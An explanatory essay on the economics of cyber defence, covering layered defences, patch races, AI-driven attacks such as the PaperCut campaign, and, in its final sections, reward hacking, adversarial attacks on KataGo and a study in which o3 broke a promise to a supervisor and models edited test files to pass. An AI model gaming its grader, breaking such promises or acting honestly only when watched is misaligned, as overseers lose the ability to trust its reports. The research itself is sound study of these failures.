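Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a formula that includes both repeated attempts and multiple layers of defence. Suppose there are *n* layers, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*, and the attacker has to get past all of them. One attempt then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. If the attacker makes *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

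1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

The table shows this chance when each layer fails 20% of the time.

| Attempts | One layer | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 80% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 92% |

With one layer, the formula reduces to the calculation behind the maxim, with attempts in place of routes. With one attempt, it reduces to *p*^*n*, which describes the attacker's dilemma if *p* is the chance of passing a step unseen. The two slogans are therefore extreme cases of the same formula, and most real organisations are somewhere in between.

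In this example, each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by five. Lohn (2026) argues from this in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks by AI systems. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time would limit five attackers to a one in 1,000 chance of a breach. About 25 such defences would do the same against a million attackers, although Lohn acknowledges that each may add expense or get in the way of people's work.

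*N* counts only attempts that differ from each other. If a worm tries the same trick on a target 1,000 times, the defences will usually stop all the attempts or none, so they count as one. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt original.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know who will attack, when, or with what knowledge of the system. But they say system designers can rarely justify assuming independence.

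### Layers that fail together

Lohn allows for this with a dependence factor, *f*. Once one layer has failed, the next fails with probability *fp* instead of *p*, so a single attempt gets through all *n* layers with probability *f*^(*n*−1) × *p*^*n*. If *f* = 2, each layer after the first fails 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts against eight layers rises from 0.3% to 28%.

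A factor of 2 is realistic for some products. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analysed tests of 37 security products against collections of up to 1,711 exploits. No single product detected every exploit, and only 3% of the 606 pairs did. Devices that inspect network traffic missed an average of 5.8% of exploits alone and 0.8% in pairs. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have missed about 0.34%, so *f* was about 2.4. Antivirus and similar products on individual computers missed 45.4% alone and 26.0% in pairs, so *f* was about 1.3, but that test used only 43 exploits.

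Frei blamed the vendors' reliance on the same sources of threat information. The products are now old, but vendors may well still share sources. Even so, a second network device was well worth having, because it cut the number of missed exploits to about a seventh.

AI may create a new common cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if the same models write, defend and test software, their mistakes will tend to coincide. Defenders benefit when their models find the same flaws as the attackers' models, but they are less protected when their own layers miss the same attacks.

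One stolen key can also defeat many defences at once. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a hacking group linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to verify users' identities. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in 2021. Combined with another flaw, the key gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online email account, however strong the owner's password was.

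Zeltser gives the common advice to make intruders pass through choke points, for example by sending all logins through one service that the defender can watch closely. That should raise the chance of detection, but it also gives many systems a shared point of failure. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers who take over identity systems to control a whole network, and advises separating the most critical systems and backups from those identity systems. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini advise making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

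### From an alert to a response

The Microsoft intrusion also shows how much one detection can achieve. The group had entered the email of 22 organisations, including the US State Department. In June 2023 the department's staff received alerts from a custom rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft then found the other 21 organisations.

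Noticing one sign exposed a worldwide campaign, as Bejtlich's version of the maxim suggests. But by then the intruders had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The rule also depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service, so other customers could not have set up the same alert.

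Many victims learn of an intrusion from someone else. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found the first evidence 52% of the time, an outsider reported it 34% of the time, and the attacker announced it in the remaining 14%. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered and those that a company's own staff stopped without calling Mandiant, so they don't show how often detection works.

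In the formula, *q* should therefore be the chance that somebody notices a step and acts on it. If staff follow up only half of the alerts in the eight-step example, *q* falls from 20% to 10%, and the intruder's chance of finishing rises from 17% to 43%. Making the alarms more sensitive may not help if the extra false alarms lead staff to ignore more alerts.

Blind spots help intruders even more. Suppose half of all intruders enter through equipment the defender cannot monitor and stay out of view throughout, while the other half face a 40% chance of detection at each step. The average chance of detection is still 20% per step, but about 51% of intruders now finish unseen, nearly all of them from the unmonitored half. Mandiant attributes some of the longest intrusions to such blind spots in appliances at the network's edge. Bejtlich acknowledged in his original post that detection depends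 on visibility, which security teams often cannot control because other departments own the computers.

### When the attack is faster than the response

The chance of catching an intruder also depends on how long the attack takes. Lohn models this by assuming that defenders are equally likely to discover the intruder at any moment. If the whole attack takes time *T*, and defenders take an average time *D* to notice an intruder and respond, the intruder finishes with probability

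e^(−*T*/*D*).

Suppose each of the eight steps takes two hours, and defenders need nine hours on average to respond. The intruder's chance of finishing is again about 17%. If each step takes ten minutes, that chance rises to 86%, even though the defenders are as competent as before. To bring it back to 17%, they would have to respond in 45 minutes on average.

Some attacks are already faster than that. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant found that when one group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of that drop probably comes from groups arranging the handover in advance rather than from faster break-ins. But defenders have lost the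 hours in which they could have cleaned up a minor infection before anyone made serious use of it.

If attackers and defenders speed up equally, *T*/*D* stays the same, although attackers can fit more attempts into a year. Defenders can also slow an attack down. Lohn suggests requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting data transfer speeds and locking accounts after failed logins.

### What a failed attempt gives away

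The table applies only if an attacker who fails has to start over. If attackers can keep their progress, layers protect far less. Against eight layers that each fail 20% of the time, an attacker who starts over after every failure needs 390,625 attempts on average, while one who has to defeat each layer only once needs about 40.

Defenders then have to catch the attacker during those attempts and repair what the attacker has broken. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, in which each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the current layer and a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. When an attacker is exposed, the defender repairs everything. Lohn puts the chance of even one breach below 5%.

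That figure is much too low, because Lohn's calculation treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts, when some get lucky and need fewer. At each layer, an attacker is about as likely to break through as to be caught first. About one in 33,000 would pass all 15 layers, so roughly three of the 100,000 would succeed. Keeping the chance of any breach below 5% would take about 21 layers. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since each extra layer halves the number of attackers who get through.

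Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, defenders blocked an attack in December and discovered a zero-day exploit in it. In March, the same attackers used a new delivery method that got past the December defences, but they reused the exploit, which the defenders now knew about. After each detection, attackers may therefore have to choose between paying for new tools and risking recognition.

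Pavlovic based his case against the maxim on this kind of learning. In his game, an attacker and a defender have equal forces and borders of equal length. A defender who only guards the border loses, because the attacker can surround the territory, see where the defence is weakest and attack there. But if the defender gives up a little ground as bait, the attacker has to come into view to take it. The defender can then anticipate the attacker's moves and eventually wins.

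Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and its attacker takes every bait. The defender also needs something it can give up. A company can set up a decoy server and study whoever breaks into it, but it gains little from studying an intruder who has already copied its most valuable file. Pavlovic adds that defenders who profile their enemies risk mistaking innocent people for attackers, and he advises setting a high threshold for suspicion. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more intruders pass unnoticed.

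He also recommended that defenders hide how their own systems work, which is more doubtful. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. Malicious hackers usually have more to gain from a flaw than those who would report it, so they are more willing to make the extra effort to examine a closed system. When there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without any effort. It also concerns only secrecy that discourages outsiders from looking for flaws. A company can publish its code and still keep secret which of its servers are decoys.

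## Shared patches and the race to install them

Catching an intruder protects one network, but a patch can protect far more people, because somebody has to find the flaw and write the fix only once. If that work costs $10,000 and ten million people install the patch, it costs a tenth of a cent per person, and another million users would add almost nothing to the total. Herley called an attack scalable when its cost barely grows with the number of people attacked, and a patch is a scalable defence in the same sense.

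A patch can undo months of a criminal's work, because the exploit stops working on every machine that gets the fix. In Varian's terms, writing the patch is a best-shot effort, since one good fix is enough for everybody. Each user has to install it separately, however, and those who never do gain nothing.

### Schneier's condition

In 1996 Schneier wrote that the odds favour the attacker. Thirty years later, Mozilla announced the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 and said that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), writing that using AI to find flaws favours the defenders, assuming they "can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly".

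Firefox is close to the best case for both parts of that condition. Mozilla employs staff to write the fixes, and the browser can usually update itself. Even so, one of Schneier's readers commented that the post made them realise they had not updated Firefox on their phone. The notes for the waiting update gave little reason to hurry, since they mentioned only "Behind-the-scenes updates to keep your browsing steady, smooth, and responsive".

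Much of the world's software has neither paid staff nor automatic updates. The best evidence on how quickly its maintainers can write patches comes from Anthropic's attempt to find flaws in a thousand projects at once.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes that effort as of 22 May 2026. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Separately, about 50 partner organisations had used the model on their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The table covers only the open-source scan.

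| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those assessed, valid and confirmed as serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the assessed candidates were real, so false alarms were a fairly small problem, although the model often overrated severity. The delays came from human work. People had assessed only 28% of the candidates rated as serious, and maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

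The 530 include some from outside the 1,094, because Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for reports straight away. The model rated 175 of these findings as serious.

Maintainers were faster than the figure of 75 suggests. Many reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches released without a public announcement. But it acknowledges that maintainers are short of capacity. Several said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they had time to design fixes. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise how much its model finds, which makes its admission about patching more credible.

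Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That total may include many minor flaws, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a company can assign its own engineers to fix its code, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers who first have to receive a report from a stranger.

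### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of this work. Their cost per accepted fix is

(*C*_G + *C*_V + *C*_R + *C*_T) / (*N* × *π*).

Here *C*_G is the cost of generating reports, *C*_V the cost of checking them, *C*_R the cost of preparing fixes and tests, and *C*_T the cost of having maintainers set priorities, review changes and release them. *N* is the number of reports, and *π* is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities.

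Pesoli and colleagues use the example of the first AI search of Firefox, in which Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22, about one in five, as vulnerabilities. Nobody published the costs, so they tried a range of plausible ones. A search costing $5,000 to $20,000 would come to $227–909 per accepted flaw. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour took between half an hour and two hours to check each report, checking would add $255–2,545 per accepted flaw. So checking may well have cost more than searching, and neither figure includes the cost of writing fixes.

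The formula is easier to interpret if one separates the costs that arise for every report from those that arise only for genuine flaws. Let *g* and *v* be the costs of generating and checking one report, and *r* and *t* the costs of preparing and releasing one fix. The cost per accepted fix is then

(*g* + *v*) / *π* + *r* + *t*.

In a hypothetical example, a search costs $100 per report, one report in five is genuine, and an expert earns $150 an hour. Checking a report takes one hour, preparing a fix takes eight, and reviewing and releasing it takes four. Each accepted fix then costs $3,050. Making the search free would save only $500, while raising the share of genuine reports from 20% to 90% would save about $970. Even if every report were free and correct, the $1,800 cost of preparing, reviewing and releasing the fix would remain.

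AI can reduce that $1,800 by drafting fixes and tests. The four hours of review are harder to reduce, because somebody has to understand what the change does. A security fix may alter how a program reads old files or handles errors, and other software may depend on the old behaviour. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a maintainer can review one such fix by hand but would struggle to understand a hundred of them.

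The total cost is also split between different people. Whoever runs the AI model pays for the search, while the maintainer of an open-source project often does the rest unpaid, on evenings and weekends. A volunteer with ten hours a week has about 43 hours a month. In the example, each genuine flaw takes 17 hours, including five spent checking five reports, so the volunteer completes about two and a half fixes a month. More reports won't raise that number, and duplicates lower it because they take time to check without leading to another fix.

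If the finder checks the reports and supplies a tested patch, the maintainer needs only the four hours of review and can complete nearly eleven fixes a month. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies that rely on open-source software to pay for checking reports and writing patches as well as for finding flaws. They propose judging these programmes by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Anthropic already pays outside security firms to check many of its findings, which spares maintainers some work but leaves confirmed flaws waiting in Anthropic's own queue.

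A maintainer can also save work by removing a whole class of attack. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches and saw the models repeatedly try to escape the browser's restrictions by a method that an earlier design change had blocked. That one change had made a family of possible flaws useless to an attacker, and nobody had to review a separate patch for each.

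### What a patch tells attackers

Unlike most other defences, a patch can help attackers find the weakness it fixes. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, an attacker can focus on the few lines that changed instead of searching millions. With open-source software, the change is often public before most users have received the new version.

Reading the patch thus makes it much easier to find the flaw, which is the first stage of the attack. An exploit built this way works only on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. This is the public phase in Rescorla's calculation.

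Developers sometimes respond by saying little about what a patch does, though 65 of the 75 patches in Anthropic's count had a public security notice. Silence may have worked fairly well when an attacker had to choose which of thousands of updates to study by hand, but it helps less if a machine can study them all. It also leaves users with little reason to install an update today, because they don't know that it fixes a serious flaw.

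Criminals have begun to automate the comparison. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a tool called exploit_agent that the company's researchers found on an exposed server. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the tool examined developers' updates, worked out which weaknesses they fixed, and could build and launch attacks on computers that hadn't installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the tool's operator had evidently broken into some systems, though Google did not say how many. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

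Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. That fits Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attacker, who prefers the exploit that takes the least effort. Automation makes an exploit for a newly patched flaw one of the easiest to get.

### Four days in August

A 2026 campaign against PaperCut's print management software, which schools and offices use, shows how little time users may have to install a patch. According to SC Media, the company issued emergency patches on 27 August for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. On 31 August another attacker began using AI to develop an exploit, starting from an empty workspace, and was running code on a victim's server in less than four hours.

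GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that this attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut systems. The systems belonged to 395 organisations in 48 countries, plus others that GreyNoise could not identify.

Other attackers had been using the flaws before a patch existed, and no public evidence shows that this attacker used the patch to learn how to exploit them. So the campaign is better evidence that patches are installed slowly than that they reveal flaws to attackers. The fix had been available for four days before the attacker started, and it could have protected the owners of those 440 systems.

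Four days is a short time for an organisation that tests each update before installing it. As a rough estimate, if owners install a patch at a steady rate *λ*, the share of machines still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*λt*), the same decay as in the model of the work-averse attacker. The table gives the share still unpatched when attacks begin, at three installation rates. The delays of 120 and 80 days are VulnCheck's median times to known exploitation for 2025 and early 2026, and the four-day delay is from the PaperCut case.

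| Attacks begin after | 90% install within six months | 90% within a month | 90% within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 22% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 80 days | 36% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 4 days | 95% | 74% | 27% |

If an attacker takes 80 days to start attacking, installing the patch within a month is nearly as good as installing it within a week. But more than a quarter of the machines in even the fastest group are still unpatched if the attacks start after four days. The smallest percentages are too low, because a steady rate of installation implies that everybody installs the patch eventually, and some owners never do.

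### A queue of flaws

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (October 2026), Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues model the earlier part of the race, up to when the patch is ready. In their model, new flaws keep appearing in a system. Defenders discover each one after a random delay, add it to a queue, and patch the flaws in the order they discovered them.

Attackers gather around a flaw in the meantime. A few arrive independently. Each active attacker also draws in others, for instance by sharing or selling the exploit, until that attacker uses the flaw once and leaves. The model needs five rates, which one can take as rates per day:

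- *d*, the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw, so that discovery takes 1/*d* days on average.
- *s*, the spare patching capacity, which is the number of flaws that defenders can patch in a day minus the number of new flaws.
- *a*, the rate at which attackers arrive independently.
- *x*, the exploit rate, at which each active attacker uses the flaw and leaves.
- *k*, the growth rate of the attackers' numbers, which is the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus *x*.

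When a team has little spare capacity, a small increase in its workload can put it far behind. A team that can patch 1.15 flaws a day and receives one a day has a spare capacity of 0.15, and the average flaw spends 1/0.15, or nearly seven days, between joining the queue and getting its patch. If new flaws rise by 10%, spare capacity falls to 0.05 and the average time rises to 20 days.

If *k* is smaller than both *d* and *s*, the expected number of attacks on a flaw before its patch is ready comes, after some rearrangement, to

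*a* × *x* × [(*d* + *s*)² − *ds* − *k*(*d* + *s*)] / [*ds*(*d* − *k*)(*s* − *k*)].

With *d* = 0.2, *s* = 0.15, *k* = 0.1, *x* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.01, discovery takes five days on average, patching takes nearly seven, and the number of attackers working on a flaw doubles about once a week.

1. The square bracket on top is 0.35² − 0.03 − 0.035, or 0.0575.
2. Multiplying by *a* and *x* gives 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.0575, or 0.000115.
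3. The bottom is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.00015.
4. Dividing gives about 0.77 attacks per flaw.

The result becomes very sensitive as the attackers' growth rate approaches the defenders' slower rate, here the spare patching capacity of 0.15.

| Attackers' growth rate | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 0.14 | 4.8 |
| 0.149 | 53 |
| 0.15 or more | infinite |

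With these numbers, about 89% of flaws are patched before the first attacker arrives, however fast attackers would have multiplied afterwards. The average number of attacks is still infinite because of the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time. Very long delays become rarer at a rate of 0.15 a day, but if attacks grow at 0.15 a day or more, they multiply at least as fast as the delays become rarer. In reality the number of vulnerable machines limits the attacks, so "infinite" is best read as "until the attackers run out of targets".

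The slower of the two defensive rates sets the threshold, so extra effort on the faster one does little good. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if defenders can move a fixed amount of effort between discovery and patching, they should make *d* and *s* equal. In the example, both would be 0.175. The expected number of attacks would then fall from 0.77 to 0.66 at a growth rate of 0.1, and from infinity to about 4 at 0.15. For an open-source project whose maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, that is an argument for spending the next dollar on patching rather than searching.

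### Why equal gains can still hurt defenders

AI can change the balance between attackers and defenders even if it helps both sides equally, as an example from Cosandal and colleagues shows. Defenders begin with a discovery rate of 0.25. They receive 0.8 flaws a day and can patch one, so their spare capacity is 0.2. Each attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the growth rate is 0.15. AI then doubles the defenders' discovery and patching rates, and the rates at which attackers arrive and draw in others.

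| | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Attackers' growth rate | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Expected attacks per flaw | 34 | infinite |

Attackers' growth is a difference, 0.4 − 0.25, so it more than triples when the first number doubles and the second stays the same. Spare patching capacity is also a difference, and it rises sixfold. Discovery only doubles because it is not a difference, so the attackers overtake it.

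The example therefore depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. If AI also doubled the exploit rate, which seems likely if agents can run attacks on their own, attackers' growth would be only 0.3, and the same formula would give about 6.6 attacks per flaw, down from the original 34. If AI-written code doubled the supply of new flaws too, every rate in the model would have doubled. The same contest would then run twice as fast, and the expected number of attacks would return to exactly 34.

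The drop to 6.6 occurs because each attacker in the model uses a flaw once and leaves, so a faster attacker spends less time drawing in others. The PaperCut attacker hit at least 440 systems and had no reason to leave after the first. For attackers like that, a higher exploit rate probably means more attacks, which would make the 6.6 too optimistic. The example does show that equal gains for attackers and defenders don't guarantee an equal contest. Finding out whether AI gives either side an advantage would require measurements of these rates, which Cosandal and colleagues did not have, so they chose illustrative numbers.

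### What the queue leaves out

The model's most important omission is installation. It assumes a flaw stops mattering once the patch is complete, but at that point many users are still exposed, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. If the model includes a random installation delay during which attackers keep multiplying, the same reasoning adds a third condition, that users must install patches faster than attackers multiply. Owners who patch 90% of their machines within six months install patches at a rate of about 0.013 a day, far below the attackers' growth rate of 0.1 in the worked example. Even if flaws were found and patches written faster, these owners would still be exposed for a long time.

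Cosandal and colleagues also tried a version in which each attacker draws in fewer others as time passes. The expected number of attacks then stays finite, because interest in the flaw dies out. This version may be closer to the truth for most flaws, since attackers ignore nearly all of them. The version with steady growth may suit the few that attackers find most useful.

The model also treats all flaws alike and has maintainers patch them in order of discovery. Real maintainers can patch dangerous flaws first, which should reduce attacks considerably if they judge the danger correctly. The model also assumes a steady state, in which flaws enter the queue only as fast as developers create them. Project Glasswing added a flood of old flaws that had built up over years. Such a flood can overwhelm maintainers for a while even if they could easily keep up with new flaws alone, but it should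 pass if developers do not create new flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

### Who misses the benefit

Large software companies are handling the many vulnerabilities being found by shipping more patches. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security equipment maker, had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its batches to keep growing. Writing a patch costs little per customer, but every customer has to install it. A hospital or school with one person to test updates before installing them now has several times as much testing to do in less time.

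Ticong (2026), in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, reports that nearly half of the compromised servers had ties to educational organisations. That may partly reflect how many of PaperCut's customers are schools, so it doesn't prove that schools patch later than other customers. But schools bear much of the harm when a product popular with them has a serious flaw and an attacker can reach hundreds of them within days.

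Late patchers used to get some protection from everyone else, because once most owners had installed a patch, the few remaining machines were often not worth the cost of a new exploit. Cheap exploits weaken that protection because attackers can profit from them with far fewer machines to target. An organisation's server is usually worth more to a criminal than a home computer, so a few hundred unpatched servers may now be enough to justify writing an exploit.

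Other owners have no patch to install. The manufacturer of a camera or a router may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, and some devices have no practical way to receive an update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Anthropic says that an attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library now has a patch, but the patch doesn't protect a device until the manufacturer includes it in an update and the device receives that update.

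A patch can harm the owners of devices that will never get the update. While a flaw is secret, they are at risk only from whoever has found it, and RAND's study suggests that a flaw can stay secret for years. Once the patch is public, any attacker can learn about the flaw, so these owners are more exposed than before, even though most users are safer.

These owners have to rely on defences that work without a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second check at login and thorough logs for detecting intruders. An owner can also cut a vulnerable device off from the internet or replace it. But each school, hospital or household has to do this work separately and pay for it, because nobody can do it once for ten million users.

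## When an optimiser searches for a gap in a fixed test

An optimiser is a process that searches many options for the one that scores best on a given measure. Unlike a burglar looking for a way into a house, it can find a gap in a test without wanting anything. If a fault in the measure gives a bad option the highest score, the optimiser selects it, because it chooses by score alone.

Developers train AI models in much this way. A model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to this process. In that model, copies of an AI agent inherit a way of behaving, and a lineage dies out if all its copies take an unrewarded action. The surviving behaviour need not be one that anyone intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when it scores well without achieving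 the task's purpose.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose that one option in 10,000 passes a test it should fail. If an optimiser makes 100,000 independent tries, the chance that they include at least one such option is

1 − 0.9999^100,000,

or about 99.995%. On average they would include ten.

This is the calculation behind the maxim, applied to tries instead of routes. It fits an optimiser better than it fits most criminals, because an optimiser keeps trying until its budget runs out, and a failed try uses only some computing time.

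The budget still matters. At ten cents a try, 100,000 tries cost $10,000. If only one option in a trillion got past the test, the same $10,000 would buy a one in 10 million chance of finding one.

An optimiser may also find a false pass without settling on it, depending on how many options pass legitimately. The table assumes 100,000 tries, ten of which pass falsely.

| Options that pass honestly | Honest passes | False share of all passes |
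|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

A gap therefore matters most when the task is too hard for the optimiser to do properly. On the easiest task in the table, an optimiser that stops at the first solution that passes would need about 100 tries, and that solution would nearly always be honest. But if the test gives a score with no upper limit, and exploiting the gap scores higher than any honest solution can, the optimiser will favour the exploit however common honest solutions are.

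### What feedback adds

An optimiser can find a gap in a fixed test in far fewer tries if its score rises as its attempts get closer to the gap. A four-digit lock, for example, has 10,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether the whole code is right needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, 40 tries are always enough. A test that gives every near miss a zero is like the lock without clicks, because the optimiser can't tell which attempts came close.

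In reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above, feedback also makes a rewarded behaviour more common, so that later attempts use it more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the amount by which one batch of training strengthens a behaviour as

*κη* × *π* × *Ā*,

where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is its average advantage in score over the rest, and *κη* is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore gains 100 times as much from a batch as an equally rewarded one found in 0.01%. It then gains faster as it spreads, an effect that *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer".

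If no attempt ever shows the behaviour, *π* is zero and so is the gain, however large the reward would have been. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point, that exploration determines which behaviours the reward is applied to. A gap can therefore stay in a test throughout training and do no harm if no attempt happens to reach it.

### Searching for a way to beat a Go program

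KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

An adversary that loses every game gets little feedback, so the researchers first trained theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions as it started to win.

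The first search found a trick that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

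They repeated the search against the patched program and found the cyclic attack, in which the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second search used 14% of KataGo's training compute, about a hundred times as much as the first. Some of that compute went to beating versions that looked ahead, but closing the first gap, which took little compute to find, probably made the next one take more.

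Amateurs could beat both adversaries at Go. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either trick against it before a deliberate search found them.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but it began winning again after it was trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo. They also tested two other defences: a different type of neural network, and nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and repairing KataGo. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives results from both papers, with the number of search steps KataGo made before each move. Tseng and colleagues consider play superhuman at 64 steps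 or more.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early pass | None | 99.9% |
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more again | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
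| 2022, after nine rounds of repair | New cyclic variant | 512 | 81% |

The version in the last row could beat all eight adversaries from its own training. The new adversary still beat it using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, though the attack weakened when KataGo searched further ahead.

The passing rule worked much better than the retraining. It blocked every version of the passing trick at once, just as the compiler in Anderson's account removes a whole class of bugs. Retraining on examples mostly taught KataGo to handle the rings it had seen. Most of the later attacks that worked reliably were still cyclic, and a human player would barely notice how they differed from the earlier ones.

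A failed search was weak evidence of safety. Three of the adversaries trained during the nine rounds did poorly, which made the versions of KataGo they faced look robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

These experiments also gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because the frozen copy of KataGo never learned from its defeats. Someone running the program on a public server might have noticed that it kept losing in the same strange way and taken it offline.

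### Models that aim at the grader

An optimiser that finds a gap by chance needs many tries. A model that has learned something about its grader may need fewer, because it can work out what the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honest work.

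To tell them apart, the researchers changed what two copies of the same model believed by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

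The table shows how often the model broke its promise at an early and a late point in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Point in training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they had not taught it to cheat. It mostly stopped cheating when it believed the grader wanted honesty, which suggests its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

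Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. They measured how far a model's coding style shifted towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred. The shift was 33 percentage points for an ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

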